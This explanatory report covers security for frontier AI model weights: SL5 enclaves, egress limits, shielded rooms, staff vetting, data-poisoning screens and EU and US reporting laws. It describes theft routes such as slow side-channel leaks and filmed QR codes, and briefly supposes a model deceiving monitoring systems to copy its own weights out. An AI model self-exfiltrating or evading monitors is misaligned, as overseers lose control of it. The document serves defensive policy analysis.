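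Commercial chips do only part of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation still depends on a protected area in the host processor, and the makers of such chips do not promise protection against physical attacks. Confidential inference lets a model work on data that only servers with proof of their trustworthiness can read. Anthropic describes it as one component of its effort to protect weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes today's confidential computing as useful but unable to withstand a long attack by a highly capable opponent. It proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them inside a sealed boundary. The module would have no general-purpose software, only a minimal interface fixed in hardware.

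Even if a chip runs only signed code, an intruder who controls the order of operations could use individually harmless ones together to steal the model. For example, one approved operation might copy a slice of the weights into temporary memory, and another might send the contents of that memory to the host. The chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved sequence, as it does in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, the developer could combine many small operations into a few large programs and verify that these leak nothing, whatever order they run in. The second method needs no help from the chip maker, but it complicates the developer's software.

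The developer depends on its suppliers for the rest. Chip makers must include such features before they send a finished design to the factory, so buyers have to ask for them years ahead. The buyer would test a sample of chips on delivery to confirm, for instance, that the host can't read the memory. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

The chips sit inside the Weight Enclave, an isolated group of machines in a single facility. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals happen there because they need the weights. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside the enclave, and every program has to pass tests and receive a signature before it runs there. Researchers and AI systems can try out unreviewed code in confined environments on a larger SL5 network, which is outside the enclave but still cut off from the internet.

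A physical limit on outgoing data, like the egress limits at SL4, separates the two. The draft leaves each company to calculate its own limit from the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

Automated research will strain this limit, because the arrangement works only if the weights are much larger than everything the model needs to send out. If 1,000 copies of a model each write 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, they produce 6.3 terabytes of text a year, over six times the size of a one-terabyte model. Keeping 99% of that text inside would leave 63 gigabytes to send out, or about 6% of the model's size. To achieve such savings, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the enclave could discard the model's intermediate reasoning and release only its answers, or that the model could send out a short plan for an experiment and leave a weaker model outside to write the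 code.

The limit also makes small leaks less worrying. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years to leak at five kilobits per second. The paper is concerned with inspectors who check a data centre under an agreement, and it argues that tolerating leaks this slow makes an air gap far cheaper to build. The same arithmetic applies to a thief who wants weights, but five kilobits per second is fast enough to steal a key or a paragraph about a training method.

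### Links, buildings and stray signals

The SL5 network can cover several sites, including offices. At each connection between sites, data passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. This follows the NSA's "Rule of Two". Both devices must meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic equipment. Government agencies and their contractors can use stronger devices that the NSA certifies itself, and the task force has yet to decide whether commercial devices are secure enough against a state. It also has to work out how to provide spares, because a device that fails stops all traffic and would cut off a site that had no replacement.

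All cables that carry enclave traffic out of the secure area also have to run through hardened conduit with alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted. Classified facilities normally need such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

Every machine and desk on the network has to be inside a "Red Zone". The construction rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that muffles speech. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and any that are required must stay shut and have shielding. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. Inside, there are no wireless devices, microphones, cameras or video calls. Guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is lying open, or within 15 if it is locked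 away.

A developer can build such a zone in San Francisco and link it to a distant data centre. Its engineers could then keep their homes, though their office would be much less pleasant than the one they have now. This helps with a concern Thiergart raised in 2025, that it would be extremely hard to get a company's best engineers to move to the desert to work beside the machines.

A machine's emanations can reveal what it is processing, so the walls contain radio shielding and separate equipment smooths the power supply. Racks that hold covered models need a further enclosure that weakens signals between one kilohertz and ten gigahertz by 100 decibels, letting through only one ten-billionth of their power. The task force is still considering whether a cheaper specification would be enough.

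In the government's own facilities, an official outside the project approves the finished rooms. Under the draft, a developer's chief security officer or site manager would approve them, so the company would certify itself. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions. It is a serious one, because a contractor can make shielding mistakes that only a specialist with the right instruments would find.

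### People and supplies

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and at the top two levels investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Staff at the fourth level must also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth, the custodians of the weights, must accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

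Only custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Operations on the weights also need two people, including a custodian. Suppose a company has 20 custodians and a foreign service has a 2% chance of recruiting each one. The chance that it recruits at least one is about 33%, but the chance that it recruits two or more is only about 6%. A capable service would try to recruit pairs who share shifts, so the real benefit of requiring two people would be smaller.

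Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest vetting a private company could feasibly do, but doubt it is enough. A company has no access to intelligence files, and to get the government's help it may need a classified contract, an information-sharing agreement or a new law. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor its staff. Many of them are not US citizens, and the task force has not yet decided how to screen those employees to an equivalent standard. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said some of them might be impossible to replace and that government clearances were too slow for the industry. She favoured a new system open to anyone who could meet its requirements and was willing to work for the American side.

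The company has even less control over its hardware supply. Buyers would keep an inventory of suppliers, pass their security requirements down to subcontractors, and examine critical parts with methods such as X-rays. They would also use several suppliers where they could, although they have little choice when buying AI chips. Moving production to the United States would take longer than the task force thinks it has.

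The task force treats data as another supply that an enemy can tamper with. Everything from outside, including code, images and training text, first enters a separate staging area. Software screens it for hidden attacks, such as examples that would plant a backdoor, and people review what the software flags. But no known method reliably detects such attacks when a skilled opponent designs them, and Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available methods are insufficient. The draft is therefore much stronger against theft than against subversion. An enclave can stop the weights from leaving, but a model trained inside it could still behave as an attacker intended.

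### A data centre that only runs finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) addresses a smaller problem. It proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that run trained models (inference) but do not train them. RAND thinks organisations could build these sites today with proven technology, whereas the task force aims for 2028 or 2029.

The design divides the data centre into strictly separate parts and connects them through data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other, so no software fault can make it work backwards. Running a model means sending questions in and getting answers out, so each direction needs its own path. Nothing can leak through the inbound diode, but weights could still leave through the outbound one, so the safety of that path depends on what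 decides which data may pass.

Here RAND relies on formal verification. Engineers write an exact description of what a component must never do, then prove mathematically that its design can't do it. Testing, by contrast, covers only the cases someone thought to try. In this design the proofs cover the rules for passing data between the separate parts, where an attacker would look for a way through. Proofs become very laborious as systems grow, which is reason enough to keep the components minimal and single-purpose, as RAND does. A proof also holds only for the design the engineers described, so it offers no protection if the factory adds something to the chip.

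A finished model is easier to secure than one in training because so little about it changes. It runs on the same program every day, so experts can spend months examining the code, while researchers who train a model constantly rewrite theirs. Its weights also stay fixed, so the operator can check at any time that nobody has altered them. Training continuously changes the weights and saves copies of them. One copy of a finished model fits in the memory of one server or a few, but a large training run needs many thousands of chips that exchange huge amounts of data. Poisoned training data can also affect every answer the model gives from then on, while a false question to a finished model affects only one answer.

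To get these advantages, RAND's design fixes the software, limits connections and admits few people, so RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. Serving a model to the public from an ordinary cloud can be riskier than training it. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that training usually happens on closely controlled machines, where the parameters keep changing. A model in service sits in the chip's memory in large unbroken blocks, which the chip reads in a predictable order. Other customers' virtual machines, other chips on the same network or a device that taps the wiring may be able to copy the weights. The paper proposes scattering the weights across the memory, so that a thief who copies it has trouble reassembling the model.

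### A national programme

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, argues that companies won't do all this alone. A company bears only part of the harm from a breach. For example, a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in wartime doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime. A developer that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that don't. Nevo therefore wants the White House to lead a two-to-three-year effort across the government.

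| Area | What Nevo asks for | Main agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Techniques for auditing AI companies' code, tools that replace insecure parts, and formal verification that non-specialists can use | NSA, the cyber defence agency CISA, the military research agency DARPA |
| Hardware | Release of government anti-tamper technology, research on secure chips, a map of the supply chain | National Science Foundation, DARPA, Commerce Department |
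| People | Faster but stricter screening, and a way for staff to report threats | CISA, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Buildings | A feasibility study, then small pilots, then full-scale secure data centres | Defense and Energy Departments |
| Operations | Mock attacks every three months, and intelligence about threats to AI systems | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

The pilot sites would run models but not do the initial training. They would test the technology, and could also house a model in an emergency if it became clear only after training that the model needed protection from states. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories.

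The mock attacks would provide the kind of trial that RAND's 2024 study lacked. Nevo wants the attackers to use secret software flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' logins, which commercial testers can't fully match. Some of the proposals also need new law. Companies may need exemptions from employment rules to screen staff this thoroughly, and Nevo cites the nuclear industry as a precedent.

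Like the task force, Nevo presents this as optional. The government would develop the tools without forcing anyone to use them, which, he argues, does not in itself slow AI progress. This is largely true of research on chips and verification, but less true of buildings, because a company can't easily convert an ordinary data centre later and so has to pay for shielding before it knows whether it will need it. State ownership raises another difficulty. Yudkowsky foresaw in 2017 that an institution strong enough to provide military-grade security might be hard to trust with the technology it guards.

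The government has taken some small steps, though they fall far short of a programme worth tens of billions. In July 2026 it published a draft of NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which identifies threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, and makes basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as a response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Like Nevo, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is concerned with supply chains. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the Commerce Department map them and use trade rules and export licences to discourage the use of Chinese components.

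### Whether anything can keep a state out

Some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 thought, with good reason, that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A state can recruit employees, intercept equipment on its way to the customer and collect software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND's list of attacks also includes armed break-ins and military takeover, which locked doors cannot stop. Much of the SL5 design depends on the chip, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who alters it during manufacture can bypass every other protection.

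Thiergart replies that developers can at least make attacks require far more resources. An operation on the OC5 scale ties up a thousand specialists, and even the strongest states can run only a few at once. A state can probably breach a developer at SL3 with one of its many routine operations, but at SL5 it would have to use one of its few large ones and forgo the other work those specialists would have done.

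Delaying a theft is also valuable, even if the state eventually succeeds. Suppose a state has a 50% chance each year of stealing a developer's best model, and stronger security lowers this to 10%. The chance that the model isn't stolen within three years rises from 12.5% to about 73%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why an imperfect defence can be worth paying for. How much the delay is worth depends on how soon the model goes out of date.

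RAND says only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations. The objection is strongest against the claim that SL5 would keep every state out permanently, which nobody in this debate makes. It is reasonable to hope that SL5 would stop most attempts to steal weights, because the limit on outgoing data does not depend on keeping intruders out, and a thief who got past it would still face a guarded building and the two-person rule.

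There is much less hope of protecting ideas or preventing sabotage. A custodian can memorise a training method and take it home. A state that can't copy a model may instead wreck the data centre's power or cooling, and the draft leaves open how far secure areas may share these systems. Companies may also choose a lighter set of building rules if they only want to protect weights and keys. A developer that did so could say its building met SL5 even if a foreign intelligence service was listening to its researchers there.

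### Training across several sites

The other objection is that the draft may make distributed training infeasible, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. Large developers may want to spread one training run over several data centres, because a single site may not have enough chips or electricity. The draft confines each enclave to one facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Anything above the limit on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted drives.

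When a model is trained across several sites, each site usually works on different examples and then sends its corrections to the weights to the others. The corrections can be as large as the model, which is two terabytes for one trillion parameters at two bytes each. Exchanging them every ten seconds would require each site to send 1.6 trillion bits per second. Over 100 days the sites would make 864,000 exchanges, whereas a courier who came once a day would allow 100. Compression and less frequent exchanges lower the required data rate, but not nearly enough for a link slow enough to stop a thief. MIRI counts this as an advantage for inspectors, because a leak of a few kilobits per second is useless for secretly training a model across sites in the usual way.

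Thiergart and colleagues suggest that separate sites could train a model by reinforcement learning and exchange corrections daily on physical drives, though they call the idea speculative. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, and each site can generate attempts for hours without contacting the others. However, the sites' versions of the model would diverge during the day, and nobody has shown that a frontier model trained this way would be as good as one trained the usual way. A state could also steal the drives in transit, though it would need the encryption key to read them.

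The rule may change, because the task force has asked for evidence on whether a pair of encryption devices, or a longer chain of them, could protect a long-distance link between enclaves from a state. The draft already permits encrypted links between sites for the rest of the SL5 network. Hardened conduit is practical between neighbouring buildings but hard to imagine between cities. If encryption proves strong enough, a network link could replace the courier, but the enclaves would need an exception to the limit on outgoing data, which an intruder might find a way to use.

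If such links can't be made safe, a developer has to fit its largest run into one facility or train at a lower security level. If it trains at a lower level, it could move the finished model to a site like the ones RAND describes. This would protect the model while it was in use, but a state that had copied a late checkpoint during training would already have something nearly as good.

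## Setting the standard in law

The SL5 draft is not binding, and a developer can rewrite its safety framework whenever its leaders agree to. Some people therefore want the law to set a minimum level of security and give a public body the power to enforce it.

Their argument starts from the same point Nevo makes in arguing for a national programme: a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, so it will spend less on security than the public would want. Governments often deal with this kind of problem by requiring companies to take precautions, as they do with factories that pollute rivers.

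A binding rule would also ease the collective action problem that the companies describe. If stricter security delayed only one developer's next model by three months, that developer might fall behind its competitors. A rule that delayed all of them would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged, but a foreign rival outside its reach would gain three months on every developer it binds.

Outsiders also can't check what developers tell them. A customer can compare two models by using them, but can't tell which company's weights are easier to steal. California's legislators acknowledge in the opening findings of their 2025 law that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but say that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53*).

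Some developers now want the law to set security standards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which an agency must approve before they carry passengers. He wants the law to require strong protection for model weights, regular penetration tests and cooperation with the government against the most capable attackers. OpenAI has also called on governments to require developers to secure their systems. A large developer that already meets a standard has a commercial reason to want it imposed on rivals, so its support is weaker evidence for such a law than it appears. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, was among the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's security rules for these models.

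### A duty to publish and a duty to protect

The American state laws require a developer to publish a security policy and follow it. Only the European Union has gone some way towards requiring a level of protection set by someone other than the developer.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this category. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that doesn't follow the Code may show in some other way that it complies with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the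 power to enforce them a year later.

The Code's security commitment, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, begins with a Security Goal, in which the developer names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is almost exactly RAND's description of OC3. They must also include insiders, which the Code defines broadly enough to cover senior managers, industrial spies who have joined the staff, and an AI model that copies itself out of the developer's systems.

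On paper, this minimum is stricter than some standards that sound similar. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes insiders with access to the weights, so it would not meet the Security Goal by itself. RAND's scoring puts planted employees at SL4, one level above the outside attackers the Code describes. However, the Code covers states only as "other expected threat actors", and the developer makes the first judgement about whether to expect them, based on what its models can do. A company close to automating AI research could hardly claim not to expect them.

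The Code's appendix lists objectives, each with a measure that achieves it. Under these measures, the developer keeps a register of every device that holds weights and encrypts the weights in storage and transit. It checks at least every six months who may access the weights, limits how fast data can leave, and runs background checks on anyone who might read or alter the weights. It also tests its staff's integrity and has a team watch for intruders. These measures fall between RAND's SL2 and SL3 lists, but the appendix omits RAND's figures for how many people may have access and how much data may leave.

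A developer may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code requires outside security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate. It also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from such a model, but a developer's older models will become exempt as downloadable models improve.

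California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against people inside and outside the company. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security or specify what kinds of attackers the developer must be able to stop. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses nearly the same words but requires the developer to describe its practices "in detail" (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026, becoming the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

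| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main security duty | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| From when | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
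| What it requires | Adequate protection; under the Code, enough to stop at least the listed attackers | A published policy on protecting weights, which the developer must follow | As in California, in detail | As in California |
| Who checks | The AI Office, which receives a full report on each model | The Attorney General can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly independent auditor |
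| Report of stolen weights | Within 5 days | Within 15 days, if the theft results in death or injury | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties, higher for repeat violations |

The New York amounts come from BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, and the Illinois dates from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The penalties differ much more than the duties do. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million for one violation is 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum is $600 million, or 3%. Even for the smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover, $1 million is only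 0.2% of revenue. The American fines are unlikely to change what a developer spends on security, though a public lawsuit by the Attorney General might.

A duty to follow one's own policy will also lead a company's lawyers to prefer vague wording. A developer that promises two-person approval for every copy of the weights breaks the law when an engineer skips it, whereas promising "appropriate access controls" commits the developer to almost nothing and makes a violation hard to prove. A company can also reduce its obligations by presenting its strictest measures as recommendations, and it can lower its requirements at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

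The Illinois audit does not remove this difficulty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a text that legislators passed at an earlier stage, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. On security, that mostly means whether the developer followed its own framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls and whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. A company that faithfully follows a weak policy could therefore pass. The auditor should still catch a company that ignores a strong policy, which hardly anyone outside a developer can do at present.

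All four instruments are about models. A developer must describe how it protects its weights, but none of the instruments sets a comparable standard for protecting the ideas behind the next model or what staff say in meetings. The American laws cover cybersecurity but don't mention operations security. If someone learned a new training method by hiding a microphone in a conference room, the developer probably would not have broken any of these rules, however careless it had been.

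### What the federal government has done

The United States has no federal law that sets security requirements specifically for frontier developers. The main proposal is the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The bill would sort developers into three tiers, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. All developers would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The larger ones would also have to follow a published framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit, and the very largest would hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

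The bill would go further than the states by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or release if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No one else in the federal government, including the president, could do so. The bill would also override state laws on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Several commentators noted that these laws would be overridden before the federal system was ready, so developers might temporarily be subject to neither state nor federal requirements in these areas.

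In September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It is voluntary, so no agency can fine a signatory that does not comply.

Meanwhile, federal agencies are working on standards that a later law could adopt. NIST (2026) held a workshop in July whose agenda includes a talk on a security standard framework for AI data centres, by a speaker from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit that works with AI developers. Speakers from RAND and the SL5 Task Force presented their own standards for SL3 and SL5 in the same session, so the groups writing competing standards are at least comparing them.

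NIST standards are voluntary, but state laws could give them some legal force. California, New York and Illinois all require a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards into its framework. Once NIST has published a standard for AI data centres, a developer that ignores it will have to disclose that publicly or give an evasive description. New York might go further by specifying what a detailed description of security must contain, because its new office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

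Export law can also restrict access. Under long-standing American rules, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country, and may need a licence. If such a control covers a model's weights or the methods behind it, the developer has to know the nationality of everyone who can open the files. These controls would disrupt companies that rely on foreign researchers, and nationality is a crude guide to loyalty. Ana Montes, for example, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence, was an American citizen.

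### One theft, four laws

Suppose all four laws remain unchanged and cover the same developer. On Monday 6 March 2028, its security team discovers that an intruder has used an engineer's stolen password to copy the complete weights of its best model. Nobody has been hurt. On 1 May, criminals use the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. On 1 June, the developer learns enough to believe that the attackers used its stolen model.

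| Deadline | Who must hear from the developer |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2028 | The EU's AI Office receives a first report |
| 8 April 2028 | The AI Office receives an update, and then another at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| 2 June 2028 | An appropriate authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of further deaths or serious injuries |
| 4 June 2028 | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services; Illinois' emergency agency and Attorney General |
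| 16 June 2028 | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The first American deadline falls 88 days after the discovery, because the state laws count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour warning has the same flaw, since it applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, and a theft isn't such an incident until somebody has been hurt. The developer may also never learn that somebody has been hurt, because it can't see what a thief does with the model on his own machines.

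Oddly, the definitions would not have required the developer to report a human thief who took the model's weights, but the developer would probably have had to report the same loss at once in all three states if the model itself had deceived the company's monitoring systems to copy the weights out. Deception of that kind is a separate category of incident, reportable whether or not anyone is injured.

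An earlier version of New York's bill, from March, had better wording. That version, which the New York State Senate still publishes, listed theft, unauthorised access and inadvertent release of model weights as safety incidents if they gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a model that could help people make weapons or attack hospitals would very likely have qualified.

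European law does better here. The Code requires a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and it lists the exfiltration of weights as an example. One phrase refers to breaches that the model's involvement led to, which is a poor description of theft by a person, but the glossary defines exfiltration to include a transfer by any "unauthorised actor". The first report describes the chain of events, the harm and the company's response. A final report, with an analysis of the causes, is due within 60 days after the developer has resolved the incident. Because nobody can force a thief to return a stolen model, "resolved" can only mean in such a case that the company has closed the security gap and done what it can about the danger.

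The consequences depend on what the investigators find. The Commission can demand information and access to the model. It can also order the company to withdraw the model from the market, though that would not affect the thief's copy, and can fine the company if its protection was inadequate. A theft alone doesn't prove that the protection was inadequate, since a strong enough attacker can defeat adequate defences.

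After a theft, the developer would be liable under California's act only if the Attorney General showed that it had broken its own framework, made a misleading statement about the framework or failed to report in time. For example, the framework might require several people to approve each new copy, while the logs show 30 copies with one approval each. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, but the act doesn't specify whether this would be one violation or 30. If the developer had promised only "robust controls", there might be no case. Under Illinois law, the first auditor after the theft should report any such lapse, and the developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of that report.

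An employee could report the theft sooner. California protects staff who work on these risks if they tell the Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety, even before anyone is injured. The state may also share reports with the federal government. Neither is a dependable substitute for requiring the company to report the theft in March, when the authorities might still have been able to find the thief or warn hospitals.

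### Rules that age and agencies without staff

Opponents of binding rules point out that any standard in a statute reflects the technology of the year it was written. For example, the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but the chairs of the Code's security chapter cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. The chairs wrote the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to about five to 15 companies. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria, and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

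Amodei used to accept a form of this objection. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so an early law could have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required disclosure, including those in California, New York and Illinois. He changed his mind when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a frontier model could do in cybersecurity. He also thinks policy is at least a year behind the technology. His argument is persuasive for weight security in particular, because experts already largely agree on the measures up to SL3.

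Legislators can also write rules that stay useful for longer. A law requiring a particular encryption chip would soon be out of date, whereas the Code states an objective and accepts any measure that achieves it. Specifying the type of attacker to defend against also helps, up to a point, but the definition of ten professionals with €1 million will need revising if AI lets one person do the work of ten.

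The shortage of qualified staff is harder to fix. To judge whether a company could stop a criminal gang, an agency needs employees who know how such gangs work. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, out of 200 working on the Act. They also wrote that the unit's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. In the United States, the head of CAISI resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, Transformer reported. California and Illinois send their incident reports to emergency-management agencies, which have much more expertise in disasters such as floods and fires than in model weights.

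More money and better hiring would help. The chairs cite Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, deciding quickly and paying well above normal government rates. New York charges large developers for the cost of overseeing them. It assigned that oversight to its financial regulator, which has enforced cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers since 2017, so it has experience questioning reluctant companies about their defences.

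States can also leave much of the checking to private auditors, but these are scarce too. A California Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require yearly audits from 2030, a delay meant to give a young industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly analysis. The final law has no such requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York also dropped its audit requirement. Illinois has given the industry until January 2028. If there are too few competent firms by then, developers will hire incompetent ones, whose reports will reassure the public but mean little.

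### The auditor as a way in

Each outside inspector is one more person with access. In January 2024 a 70-billion-parameter model leaked from the French developer Mistral, apparently through an employee of a company that Mistral had shared it with. Meta's LLaMA model appeared on the message board 4chan a week after its announcement, although Meta had meant to release it gradually to researchers and partners. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe both cases as warnings about audits, but neither leak came from an auditor. In both cases, the developer had given outsiders a complete copy of the weights.

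How much an inspector needs to see depends on the job. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework needs policies, access logs and interviews, but rarely the weights. These records are also sensitive, because a list of the company's lapses shows an attacker where to start. An evaluator who tests what a model can do needs much more access. The Code tells developers to give evaluators access, as appropriate, to the model's internal calculations and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and it suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for months, may learn as much as an employee knows.

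Evaluators with access to a developer's weights add some risk of a leak, and the risk is greater if their firm audits several developers. Suppose that 50 employees can reach the weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 39%, and ten evaluators with the same access and reliability would raise it to about 45%. But an auditing firm may work for several developers, and a foreign intelligence service that recruited one of its senior partners could learn the weaknesses of every client. No single employee of a developer could reveal that much. If only a few firms are qualified, each becomes an unusually attractive target.

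Developers could respond by letting outsiders use the model only through an API. Volkov and colleagues think this prevents leaks but makes the inspection inadequate, because testers who see only the model's answers tend to miss hidden faults and can do almost no interpretability research. They propose supervised access in a guarded and shielded room, much like the SL5 draft's Red Zones. Auditors would hand over their phones and bags at the door and could then examine the model freely.

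This protects weights very well. An auditor who memorised a thousand of a model's numbers every day would need about 2.7 million years to memorise a trillion. Volkov and colleagues believe that such rooms could easily be worth their cost if developers or universities shared them, but have not worked out that cost or how much the rooms would slow auditors down.

They also suggest a cheaper option, a locked-down laptop with no ports that only connects to the developer's research system. They reason that a screen and a keyboard let data out only as fast as a person can read, but this assumes an honest user. A dishonest user working at home could display the weights as a rapid series of QR codes and film the screen. Each code holds just under three kilobytes, so at ten codes a second, copying a terabyte would take about 13 months, or less with several codes on the screen at once. The developer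 would have to watch for unusual activity and limit what the system displays. A guarded room where nobody has a camera is much safer for a model whose theft would be disastrous.

The existing rules allow these precautions. The Illinois text lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises and bar them from copying, removing or taking notes on what they read. The Code requires evaluators to have their own security procedures, and developers' duty to give them access doesn't override the background checks it requires for anyone who might gain access to unreleased weights.

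To protect the integrity of evaluations, the Code forbids developers to store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission. This conflicts with security monitoring, because a security team normally inspects this traffic to catch anyone trying to extract a model. The team can avoid most of the conflict by limiting how much data leaves the room, which doesn't require reading any of it.

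Auditors can remember a training method after they leave a secured room, and so can officials who read about one at their desks. Developers' reports to the AI Office must include summaries of new architectures that materially improve efficiency, descriptions of training techniques that make it easier to split a run across several sites, and the methods planned for the next six months. Developers may withhold details only where national security law requires it. A few paragraphs of these reports could be as useful to a rival as anything on the developer's own servers, and a spy could steal them from the AI Office in Brussels instead of from the developer. The Commission could reduce this risk by sending its experts to read the most sensitive passages on the developer's premises, but they would then find it harder to compare companies.

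## The case against very strict security

All the proposals so far would make it harder to reach a model or to learn how it works. Most of the people they hinder are researchers, outside safety testers or engineers with deadlines, and very few are thieves. Critics think the harm to legitimate work can outweigh the benefit of preventing a theft. Some worry about slower work, and others about how secrecy affects a research company. Supporters of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, doubt that hiding a model makes the public safer.

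### Falling behind

Strict security slows research mainly by making people wait. A researcher who wants a new software library waits for the security team to review it, and one who needs the weights themselves waits for approval or for a place in the isolated room. Each wait may be short, but researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next, so the delays add up. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and security permanently cuts its research speed to 90% of the rival's. It then loses a tenth of a month of its lead every month, so the lead disappears in two and a half years. At 75% of the rival's speed, the lead lasts one year.

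A company that falls behind may earn less and so have less to spend on security. If a more careless company overtakes it, the public may also be worse off. Roger Dearnaley illustrates this with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If a developer thinks AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well in its own hands and only 60% in anyone else's, he writes, stopping alone is a bad bet. The same would be true of security so strict that the developer loses its lead. The 80% figure is the weak point of this argument, because each company is estimating its own trustworthiness, and its rivals presumably rate themselves just as highly.

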